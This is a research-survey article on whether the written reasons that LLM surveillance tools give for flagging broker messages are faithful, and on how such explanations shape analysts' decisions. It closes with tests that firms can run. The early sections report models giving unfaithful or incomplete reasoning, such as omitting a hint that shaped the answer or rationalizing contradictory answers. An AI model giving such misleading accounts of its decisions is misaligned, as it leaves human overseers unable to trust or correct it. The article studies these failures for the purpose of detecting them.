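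Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user would see. In a keyword search, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt required them to select exactly one answer and didn't ask for a justification. Either way, a surveillance product that displays only the model's closing sentence may omit an influence that appears in its reasoning. A firm should find out which of the two texts its analysts see.

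Researchers have also found misleading reasoning without planted hints like the note about a Stanford professor, which a broker's email wouldn't contain. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested 15 leading models on 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that differed only in the order of the items compared. A model might answer "yes" both when asked whether X is larger than Y and when asked whether Y is larger than X, and argue fluently for each answer. The researchers concluded that several lines of evidence favored rationalization over the possibility that the models had simply recalled different facts each time.

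*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) changes ordinary prompts to find out what affects a model's choices. It reports some cases in which the reasoning makes no false claim about the cause but omits an important part of the decision, so nobody could have predicted the choice from it. These are individual examples, and the researchers leave a systematic count to future work. The reason a surveillance model gives for flagging a message could easily be incomplete in the same way. For example, "The sender wants to talk before results come out" is a fair description of the broker's message but doesn't mention the phone.

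### Evidence closer to flagging

None of these experiments involved flagged messages. Content moderation is a closer match because the system also has to find rare violations in short texts and justify each one to a person.

*Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects hate speech in English, French and Greek and explains its decisions. One part matches words against a vocabulary of derogatory terms and has a language model decide whether each match is offensive in context. Another part has a language model judge the whole text without the vocabulary. If both parts flag the text, a language model merges their explanations into one. The reader then sees an edited account of both decisions and can't tell which part found what.

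Eighteen people who work with organizations on hate speech, online safety and digital rights rated the explanations. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the language model, content scored an average of 4.24 out of 5 in English and 3.35 in Greek, where the system raised more false alarms. Fluency scored higher, at 4.66 in English and 4.12 in Greek. Across the languages, raters complained most often about irrelevant information and wordiness. Liartis and colleagues observed that explanations for misclassified texts tended to include extra material to justify the decision, and sometimes exaggerated how toxic a text was.

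This is a useful warning for surveillance, where most alerts are false alarms. An analyst who opens a harmless message may find a longer and more strained explanation for the flag than they would for a message that breaks the rules. But Liartis and colleagues based this finding on the raters' feedback, and didn't measure how often padding occurred or test whether the explanations were faithful. Some of the "irrelevant information" may even have accurately described why the model flagged the text. If a model flags a harmless text because of something irrelevant, a faithful explanation has to mention it, and a rater will mark the explanation down.

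Patil (2025) made a more quantitative comparison in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*. DeepSeek-R1 classified about 100,000 film reviews, news items and short descriptions, and explained each answer. Patil also trained simple classifiers that give every word a visible weight. For each text, Patil used these classifiers to identify up to five words that counted most strongly for a label and up to five that counted most strongly against it, then checked which of them appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation.

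| Texts | DeepSeek-R1's answer | Share of supporting words mentioned | Share of contradicting words mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions | Correct | 52% | 12% |
| Short descriptions | Wrong | 30% | 21% |
| News items | Correct | 53% | 15% |
| News items | Wrong | 47% | 25% |
| Film reviews | Correct | 28% | 13% |
| Film reviews | Wrong | 21% | 20% |

Explanations of wrong answers mentioned fewer supporting words and more contradicting ones. Patil takes this as evidence that explanations are related to real cues in the text and aren't just invented. The method can't show that the contradicting words are a sign of dishonest explanation, because Patil counts words for or against the label that the simple classifier chose. Suppose this classifier correctly calls a film review positive and DeepSeek-R1 wrongly calls it negative. The word "boring" then counts as contradicting evidence,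 although it supports DeepSeek-R1's answer and may well have caused it. Both an honest explanation of the mistake and an invented one would mention "boring", so the word doesn't help a reader tell them apart.

Patil acknowledges that the comparison measures agreement with outside classifiers, not faithfulness to the model's own process. A small check suggests that the words had some influence. When Patil removed contradicting words from the news items, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose to 87.7 percent, compared with 85.4 percent when random words were removed.

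### The case for self-explanations

The evidence so far suggests that written reasons are unreliable, but much of it comes from experiments designed to catch failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such tests will become less informative as models improve, because stronger models are less likely to follow a planted hint. They propose testing whether an explanation helps its reader predict how the model will behave in similar cases, as a good explanation should.

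For example, a model judges from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then sees a slightly different patient and guesses what the first model will conclude. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

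If the predictor is right in 80 of 100 cases without the explanation and 85 with it, the explanation removes 5 of the 20 errors, a gain of 25 percent.

Mayne and colleagues ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with average gains of 11 to 37 percent. The result held when the researchers used the models' reasoning text instead of the explanations written for users. The altered cases came from real datasets, so they were closer than planted hints to what a model might be given in use.

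To check whether any plausible explanation would help as much, the researchers replaced the models' own explanations with ones from other companies' models that had given the same answer. The substitutes helped slightly less. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 percent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 percent with the substitutes, and the other families showed smaller differences in the same direction. A model's explanation of its own decision therefore seems to contain some information that other models lack.

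The substitutes achieved 88 to 95 percent of the gain from self-explanations, which is also relevant to tools in which a second model writes the reason. Models from different companies probably weigh a patient's age and symptoms in similar ways, so one can often explain another's answer by describing the factors that would have affected its own. This is less likely to work when the deciding system is influenced by something unusual, such as an email signature, because the writing model has no basis for mentioning it.

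Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. For most of the large recent models, the rate was between 6 and 8 percent. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It chose not to steer, citing a principle against active intervention, but it did steer when the researchers swapped the men and women.

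Results for human readers are less encouraging. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 percent without explanations to 63.4 percent with them, or around 15 more correct predictions in 700, while their confidence rose much more. AI judges improved far more, and explanations that GPT-4 and two other models wrote after answering helped these judges about as much as step-by-step reasoning did. People did best when an explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question. By that standard, "any request to use a phone the firm doesn't record" is a more useful reason than "suspicious tone".

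Other researchers have tried to train models to describe themselves better. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose between options such as apartments or refrigerators on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had random preferences about five features, such as ceiling height. The training data included the choices but not the preferences behind them. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o how heavily it weighed each feature, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights they inferred from its choices. The correlation for the original GPT-4o was only 0.10, so common sense doesn't explain the result.

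Further training on correct reports raised the correlation to 0.74. For preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled, the training raised it from 0.46 to 0.71. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people describing their own choices is about 0.80. However, the researchers named the five features in their question, so GPT-4o didn't have to identify which features mattered, as a surveillance model would if asked why it flagged a message.

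In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with hints and recorded whether its answer changed when they removed the hint. They then trained a copy of the model to predict the result, including the new answer. The untrained model predicted this exactly right 8.9 percent of the time, and the trained copy 83.4 percent. Llama-3.1-8B, a different model given the same training, reached 58.1 percent.

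This resembles having a second model write the reason, because the researchers trained only the copy and left the deciding model unchanged. The copy was accurate because it had been trained on recorded effects and was similar to the original. A surveillance vendor could try the same approach by deleting phrases from thousands of messages, rescoring them and training a model to report the results. Without that training, asking a model to explain a score is more like using the untrained Qwen. Li and colleagues still advise checking such reports against direct tests when the stakes are high.

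### How both sets of results can be true

The hint experiments test whether a text mentions one specific influence, while Mayne and colleagues measure whether it improves predictions on average. A text that correctly names three of four influences will usually improve predictions, but it fails a hint test if the influence it omits is the hint. Even with an average gain of a third, a small share of explanations could still mislead everyone who reads them.

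The influences also differ in whether people would normally cite them as reasons. Age and chest pain are proper grounds for a medical judgment, and models are trained on many explanations that cite them, but few people would justify an answer by citing a stray hint. Young describes a study in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Whether an influence appears in the text evidently depends on more than its strength.

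When models predicted people's incomes in Mayne and colleagues' study, changes in education and occupation raised the rate of highly misleading explanations, but changes in sex, race and age didn't. The models apparently had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts. These results don't fit well with the idea that models leave out whatever would look bad, which the evidence above might suggest.

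To settle the question for surveillance, researchers would have to test whether the written reasons reveal both policy-related and improper influences, using the same model and messages. They could collect the reasons for several hundred flags, then change one detail of each message at a time. Some of these details would be covered by the firm's policy, such as the phone and the timing, and others would be irrelevant to it, such as the sender's trading desk or email signature. If the reasons predicted the effects of changing the policy-related details but not the irrelevant ones, both sets of earlier results would apply. Analysts could then give some weight to reasons that cite policy matters, while the firm looked for improper influences by other means. If the reasons didn't predict even the effects of changing the phone and the timing, the favorable results from medical and business profiles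 wouldn't carry over to broker messages.

### A good reason and the model's reason

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes producing a plausible rationale from identifying the source of a decision. For a reviewer, this means asking whether the message supports the stated concern and whether the flag depended on that concern. The broker's message shows that the answers can differ. The last row assumes that the classifier also flags a harmless remark about a phone.

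| Message | Reason shown | Does the message support the concern? | Did the flag depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call my other phone before the numbers come out | The sender asks the client to use another phone | Yes | Yes |
| Call my other phone before the numbers come out | The sender may be sharing inside information ahead of results | Yes, enough to look into | No, the classifier would flag the message without the timing phrase |
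| Call my other phone before the numbers come out | The sender promises the client a profit | No | No |
| My other phone has a better camera | The sender mentions another phone | No, the remark is harmless | Yes |

To escalate a message, an analyst needs only a good reason. If the broker did pass on unpublished results, it doesn't matter that the classifier reacted to the phone. The suggestion about inside information was a useful lead, which the analyst can check against the earnings calendar and the broker's access to the company.

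Closing an alert is riskier. Suppose the analyst investigates the inside-information theory and finds that "the numbers" were government employment figures, which everyone receives at the same time. The stated reason was wrong, so the analyst closes the alert. But the phone phrase triggered the flag, and nobody has checked whether the broker was moving a client conversation to an unrecorded line. Disproving the stated reason clears the message only if that reason was the model's actual and complete basis, or if the analyst has also read the message for other problems. Reading a nine-word message that way takes a few seconds, but in a forty-message thread the written reason will often determine which part the analyst reads.

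The model's actual basis matters even more to the people who adjust the tool. Suppose analysts close 200 alerts in a month as false alarms, and the written reasons all cite inside information. The surveillance team concludes that the classifier scores talk of earnings too highly, and has the vendor retrain it with many harmless messages about results dates. If the phone phrase was causing the high scores, most of the false alarms will continue. The retraining will also have made the classifier give less weight to earnings talk, which was not causing the false alarms and might have helped it catch a real leak.

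## How explanations change reviewers' decisions

An analyst with a full queue rarely has time to test the reason given for a flag before judging the message, so the reason's effect on that judgment matters a great deal. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes the usual aim of explanations as helping moderators judge faster, more accurately and more consistently. Accuracy is the difficult part because the analyst has to accept correct flags and also reject wrong ones, and an explanation may make one of these easier and the other harder.

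### Right flags and wrong flags

Suppose a tool flags 100 messages, 10 of which break a rule, and shows the analyst only a score. The analyst escalates 25 of the 100.

| | Flag is right (10 violations) | Flag is wrong (90 harmless messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst accepts the flag and escalates | 7, correct | 18, too much reliance |
| Analyst rejects the flag and closes it | 3, too little reliance | 72, correct |

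Reliance is appropriate when the reviewer escalates violations and closes harmless messages. Over-reliance means accepting an AI output that the reviewer would have rejected after a careful, independent reading.

Now the vendor adds a written reason to each flag, and the analyst escalates 8 of the violations to a senior reviewer instead of 7, and 27 of the harmless messages instead of 18. Acceptance has risen by ten percentage points for right and wrong flags alike. The firm might be happy with that result, but it could have got much the same one by telling analysts to escalate more often. If the reasons had helped the analyst tell right flags from wrong ones, the analyst might have escalated 8 violations and 9 harmless messages. A useful experiment therefore has to report acceptance separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

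### What researchers knew before language models

Early studies often found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people working alone identified deceptive hotel reviews 51 percent of the time, people with AI help 75 percent and the AI alone 87 percent. With such a system, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will make them more accurate, but using the AI alone would be more accurate still.

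Bansal and colleagues instead chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89 percent of the time, and those who also saw the words behind the recommendation highlighted were right 88 percent of the time. Although the average barely changed, explaining the recommendation on the beer reviews and LSAT questions improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. The book reviews didn't fit this pattern, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there without help.

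*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Working with AI improved results when people were better than the AI at the task, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

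The same researchers now run an automated version of the analysis, limited to generative AI. Its October 2026 release, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. They did worse by 0.35 than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, though that comparison uses only 171 results. The gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations. This is limited evidence that explanations help, because it compares different experiments and measures only the gain over unaided people. When the AI performs better than people, explanations can produce that gain just by persuading people to follow it.

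In a surveillance queue where nine in ten flags are false alarms, a careful analyst will easily outperform a policy of escalating every flag. So the experiments in which people did better than the AI are probably more relevant here, and they support keeping the analyst.

### Written reasons from language models

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, with answers from a fictitious AI system. Half of the answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither.

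| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of that drop in agreement with wrong answers. Explanations also raised people's confidence, whether or not Theta was right.

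When Theta's answer was wrong, people agreed with it 70 percent of the time if its explanation contradicted itself and 83 percent of the time if the explanation was consistent. Readers can evidently use contradictions as a warning. If a model writes more coherently, its explanations will contain fewer contradictions to warn them, whether or not its answers improve.

The form of the explanation may also matter. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and crowd workers on decisions about tutoring and found that written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance, while highlighting words in the text did not. A firm that replaces highlighted phrases with written reasoning may therefore increase the risk of over-reliance, even if its analysts prefer the new format.

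Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a clear exception. They gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with AI answers that were right 60 percent of the time. People who saw only the answer followed the AI 62.5 percent of the time when it was right and corrected it 27.5 percent of the time when it was wrong. With explanations from a language model, these figures rose to 89.2 and 47.5 percent, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5 to 72.5 percent. Each condition had only 20 people, but a 24-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

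The same researchers also tested visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. Language-model explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on these, and people corrected only 16.2 percent of the AI's mistakes. The likely reason is that a reader can check a verbal argument against the LSAT question line by line, whereas checking a verbal account of a visual pattern is about as hard as solving the puzzle. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier work finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An analyst can easily check an explanation that cites a request to use another phone, but would find it harder to check one that cites a suspicious tone.

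Giving reviewers easy access to the evidence also helps. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, with two source documents one click away. Participants used 73 percent of the correct verdicts and 36 percent of the incorrect ones, and explanations made no reliable difference to either figure. But only 55 to 57 percent of participants who had an explanation opened both documents, compared with 83 percent of those without one. Reading less did no measurable harm when the documents were short and the explanation summarized them, but it may do harm when the evidence is a long email thread.

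### Professional analysts

Most of these participants were crowd workers whose only stake was a small payment. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) had three professional fraud analysts review real purchases from an online retailer, 500 in each condition. About 15 percent were fraudulent. The analysts could approve, decline or escalate each purchase, as in their normal work.

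In a study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, a risk score cut analysts' average decision time from 79 seconds to 51 and raised their accuracy from 77 to 82 percent. Adding a list of the features behind the score, produced by LIME or one of two similar methods, slowed them to between 58 and 67 seconds and did not improve their decisions. It did make them more confident, as they were sure of 27 to 36 percent of their decisions with explanations, compared with 24 percent with the score alone. The researchers also showed the analysts lists of randomly chosen features. The analysts said these lists were poor but decided about as well as they had with the real ones.

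The analysts caught 49 percent of the fraud with the score alone and about 39 percent with the three explanation methods. With roughly 75 frauds per condition, that difference could be due to chance. It could also come from the order of the conditions, since all three analysts saw the explanations last and approved more purchases as the experiment went on.

This history should make firms cautious about testimonials. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes one month of using a system to detect money mules, people whose bank accounts help criminals move money. The three analysts said the system's written narratives made alerts easier to sort. The share of alerts worth pursuing also rose, from 61 percent under the old system to over 89 percent, but the new detector alone could explain that rise.

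### Trusting the tool too much, or tuning it out

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own checking. *Trusting the Tool* separates two kinds of error. People commit errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when an analyst escalates an innocent message because the system's reason for flagging it sounds convincing. They commit errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system didn't point out. An analyst who investigates the highlighted sentence in an email but misses a problem in the unread attachment has made an error of omission, even if the sentence was worth investigating.

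Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied such errors in 2,784 people who checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company emissions reports. Participants caught 82 percent of the misspelled or invented numbers and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong row or year. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that required applying a written rule about which emissions count, although the rules were on the same screen. Compliance review consists largely of applying written rules. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors, and offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no difference.

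Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer mistaken objections, and their accuracy hardly changed. In that experiment, the extra work fell on people who disagreed with the AI. In a surveillance queue, it often falls on analysts who agree with the tool, because they can close a flag with a click and a stock phrase, while escalating it means writing up the case and defending it to a supervisor. If analysts avoid work in the same way, they will lean toward disagreeing with the tool.

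False alarms push reviewers in the same direction. An analyst who has closed hundreds of harmless messages about phones may close the next one immediately, and be right nearly every time. Security teams call this alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large site where only about one alert in 10,000 came from a real attack. In anti-money-laundering work, *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) warns that analysts spend most of their effort on low-risk alerts while risky patterns wait in the queue or go unnoticed.

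The experimental evidence for habitual dismissal is weaker than its reputation suggests. Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, had 51 people sort 50 security alerts about suspicious logins. Half of the alerts were false alarms for one group, and 86 percent were for the other. In each group, about three-quarters of people judged the average alert correctly. People in the second group would have scored 86 percent by dismissing everything, so they were clearly still reading the alerts. But half of them finished within about 16 minutes, and a habit that forms over months of false alarms wouldn't appear in a session that short.

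The comparison also shows why a firm shouldn't judge analysts by overall accuracy. In the invented queue of 100 flags, an analyst who closes everything is right 90 times but misses all 10 violations, while the analyst in the table is right 79 times but catches seven of them.

If analysts close too many flags by habit, persuasive explanations that make them accept more flags, correct or not, might still do some good, because analysts would catch a few real violations they would otherwise have dismissed. None of the earlier experiments tested this. Any benefit would disappear if the tool began to recommend closing alerts as well as opening them, because both trust in the tool and fatigue would then lead analysts to close alerts.

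### Deciding first, and seeing both sides

One remedy is to make reviewers commit to a decision before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. It can also leave people attached to their own mistakes. In another of their experiments, Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles alone, then with the AI's answer, then with its explanation. Accuracy was 37.0 percent alone, 49.8 percent with the answer and 48.8 percent with the explanation, though participants knew the AI was right about 76 percent of the time. The surer they were at the start, the less often they switched to a conflicting answer. No group saw the AI's answer immediately, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap between the participants' accuracy and the AI's came from deciding first.

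In surveillance, a decide-first screen would show the message, take the analyst's decision and then reveal the tool's reason for flagging it. The analyst would still know the tool had flagged the message, because only flagged messages reach the queue. The screen would protect against a misleading reason, such as a theory about inside information that draws attention away from the unrecorded phone, but it would do little to help an analyst who assumes every flag is a false alarm.

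Another remedy is to present arguments for and against each option and recommend none. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this on a task close to compliance work in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a mock social network and choose the law each post broke. One group got a single AI recommendation with a short rationale, one got pros and cons for several laws, and one got no help. Both AI groups got correct help on one illegal post and misleading help on another. In the pros-and-cons version, the misleading help gave the wrong law the stronger arguments.

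| | One recommendation with a reason | Pros and cons |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right law when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Chose the right law when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The advantage was largest when the AI's wrong answer was plausible. When it suggested an irrelevant law, people often noticed without help. The difference in the second row could be chance, but if we take it at face value, we get a rough rule for choosing between the designs. Showing pros and cons gains 28 points when the AI is wrong and loses 4.7 points when it is right, so it is the better design overall if the AI is right in less than about 86 percent of cases. Few surveillance tools come close to that, since most of their flags are wrong.

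That comparison needs some care, because the AI's mistake in this experiment was naming the wrong law for a post that was illegal, while analysts usually have to deal with harmless messages that were flagged. Seeing pros and cons also didn't improve the reasons participants wrote in their reports, which matters to a firm that must later show why an analyst closed a flag.

The extra 32 seconds made the task about 16 percent longer. If reviews slowed by the same proportion, a team of 23 analysts would need three or four more people to keep up. Reviewers may also dislike the format. When Bansal and colleagues highlighted the evidence for both possible answers, participants rated those explanations less useful than one-sided ones, although accuracy was about the same.

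A firm could save time by showing both sides only when the model's confidence is low. Bansal and colleagues also tested this. People followed the AI less often on the low-confidence cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. The approach also needs a model whose confidence tracks its accuracy. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of AI content moderators, found them overconfident on average, and sending their low-confidence cases to people reduced errors far more for some models than for others.

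### The dispute over human oversight

If reviewers correct AI errors this unevenly, a rule requiring human review might do less than it appears to. Ben Green makes this argument about public agencies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people don't reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, so a policy that relies on them to do so leaves the harm in place while making everyone feel safer about adopting the algorithm. The agency then faces less pressure to ask whether it should use the algorithm at all, and can avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. In a securities firm, this would mean buying a weak surveillance tool because an analyst reviews its flags, then blaming the analyst when a violation gets through.

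The experiments only partly support Green's starting point. People who saw language-model explanations corrected 16 percent of the AI's mistakes on the visual puzzles, 17 percent on Kim and colleagues' factual questions, 47.5 percent on the LSAT questions, and 74 percent when Sekwenz and colleagues gave them pros and cons. Reviewers catch some of the AI's mistakes and miss others, and the share they miss depends heavily on the task and on what the screen shows them, both of which a firm can partly control.

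Defenders of human review reply that reviewers bring context as well as catching errors. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation needs people because a language model judges from past language and not from how a community speaks now. An analyst may also know that a broker's desk phone broke on Monday, which no model could learn from reading the message. The 2026 meta-analysis fits this reply fairly well, since combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that such comparisons don't establish a cause. Analysts do a different part of the task when they check the phone records, but they mostly repeat the model's part when they reread the message and agree with the model's reason.

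A named reviewer also gives regulators someone to question and the people affected someone to appeal to. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a video platform's system that accepts a model's label automatically only when the model's confidence is high, and sends the rest to people. Staff spot-check the automatic labels at the same rate as human ones, and labels corrected on appeal become training data. The reviewers therefore improve the tool as well as individual decisions, which answers part of Green's objection.

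Appeals work less well in surveillance because they can correct only wrongful escalations. An adviser will hear about an escalation and can object, but when an analyst wrongly closes a flag, the client who lost money doesn't know the flag existed and the adviser has no reason to bring it up. The reply to Green is therefore strongest for the 18 harmless messages in the first table that the analyst escalated, and weakest for the three violations that the analyst closed.

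## How a firm can test the explanations it is given

A compliance team can change a flagged message and run the tool again, which often shows whether the stated reason was the tool's actual basis for the flag. Most of the tests researchers use for this don't require access to a model's internal workings. FINRA's rules don't set pass marks for these tests, so a firm should write down its own before seeing any results.

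*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation unsound if it cites something that didn't influence the answer, and incomplete if it omits something that did. The inside-information reason given for flagging "Call my other phone before the numbers come out" has both faults. It cites the timing, which could be removed without changing the flag, and omits the mention of another phone, which the flag depended on.

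### Removing the cited phrase

For this test, the team samples perhaps 200 recent flags with their reasons. For each flag, the team deletes the text that the reason cites, runs the tool again, and checks whether it still flags what remains.

Without the timing phrase, the broker's message scores 0.86. That is above the firm's threshold of 0.80, so the tool would still have flagged the message, and a reason that cites only the timing fails the test. Without the phone phrase, the message scores only 0.38, so a reason that cites the phone passes.

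A true reason can also fail the test. Suppose a broker writes, "Call my other phone and delete this chat", and either request is enough for a flag. If the reason cites the phone and the team deletes that phrase, the tool still flags the message because of the request to delete the chat. To catch such cases, the team can also run the tool on the cited phrase alone. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that give reasons, uses both measurements, which it calls comprehensiveness (deleting the cited phrase) and sufficiency (keeping only that phrase). The scores for the second message below are invented, and the last row uses a classifier that flags the first message only when both phrases are present.

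| Message and cited phrase | Score without the phrase | Score with only the phrase | What the scores suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Call my other phone before the numbers come out", citing the phone | 0.38 | 0.86 | The flag depended on the phone |
| The same message, citing the timing | 0.86 | 0.38 | The reason is wrong about the flag |
| "Call my other phone and delete this chat", citing the phone | 0.88 | 0.86 | Either request was enough, and the reason names one |
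| The first message in the other classifier, citing the phone | 0.24 | 0.72 | The phone mattered, but the reason is incomplete |

A reason that quotes the whole message would pass both ways, so the team should also delete each cited phrase separately.

Luo and colleagues use a similar edit to repair a model's answers. Their software deletes whatever the explanation didn't cite as an influence, reruns the model and returns the new answer. They tested it on factual questions with a user's opinion about the answer added. The correlation between what influenced a model and what its explanations cited rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. The method makes sense in hiring, where an unmentioned influence such as gender shouldn't count anyway, but it would be dangerous in surveillance. If the explanation cited only the timing, the software would delete the phone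 phrase, the score would fall to 0.38, and the flag would disappear even though the broker had asked the client to call another phone.

The closest published case to a surveillance test comes from chatbot safety. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a model that flags unsafe requests and lists the phrases that made them unsafe. When they deleted all the listed phrases, the average probability of "unsafe" fell from 0.99 to between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on the training and test data. The phrases probably mattered, but the researchers did not compare this with deleting the same amount of other text, and a shorter request may score as safer whatever is removed. The analysis also covers only correct flags. A surveillance team should include plenty of false alarms in its own test, since they make up most of its queue.

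An edited message can mislead the test if the edit makes it unnatural. If the team deletes only the word "phone", it gets "Call my other before the numbers come out", and the score may change because the sentence is broken. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) warns that results on such inputs partly reflect the model's prior assumptions and the random seed used in training. Replacing words with a redaction marker can also mislead the test, because a surveillance model might well rate a redacted message as more suspicious than the original. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method of this kind, in which the model redacts the words it identifies as important and then classifies the result.

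Retraining the model on edited texts would make such texts less unusual for it, but *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that the results would then no longer describe the model in use. A simpler precaution is to make two edits, one that deletes the phrase and one that replaces it with something harmless. In the running example, the replacement version, "Call my office line before the numbers come out", scores 0.20, so both edits indicate that the flag depended on the mention of the other phone. If the two edits point to different conclusions, the team should treat the result as unclear.

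A reasonable pass mark is that removing the cited text clears at least 80 percent of the flags, and does so at least twice as often as removing the same amount of uncited text. With 200 flags, an 80 percent result has a margin of error of about six points. A pass shows that the reason points to the right words, but not that it interprets them correctly. For example, "The sender wants to use an unrecorded phone" and "The sender is recommending a new phone" would get the same result because they cite the same phrase.

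### Running the same message again

A language model's answers vary from run to run, and *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that removing a comma can change one. Before drawing conclusions from an edited message, the team should therefore measure how much the tool's output varies without a substantive edit. It could submit 100 unedited messages ten times each, along with copies that differ only by a space or a comma. It should include many messages that score near the threshold, because one that scores 0.99 will rarely cross it.

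The firm might require that 95 of the 100 messages get the same verdict every time, and that the reasons given for those messages cite the same phrase in at least nine runs out of ten. If the tool falls short, the firm will need to run each edited message several times in the other tests. Ten identical answers do not establish that the tool is consistent on a particular message, because a model that departs from its usual answer one time in four will still give that answer ten times in a row about 6 percent of the time.

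A tool can pass a consistency test with false reasons if it gives the same ones each time. A tool that stores its first answer and displays it again will always pass.

Mayne and colleagues estimated how far this randomness limits the share of prediction errors that explanations can remove. They ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score of a perfect predictor, who always knows each model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, this predictor would remove 78 percent of the errors, while the model's explanations removed 36 percent. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91 and 35 percent. Randomness therefore explains some of the errors that the explanations did not remove, but less than half of them for either model.

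### Changing a detail that shouldn't matter

The team submits pairs of messages that differ only in a detail the firm's policy doesn't mention, such as the sender's name, trading desk or email signature. It then counts the pairs that get different verdicts.

Suppose 1,000 messages go through the tool once with an equities desk in the signature and once with a bond desk. The tool flags 40 of them only in the equities version and 15 only in the bond version. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, ignores the pairs that agree:

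(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 11.4

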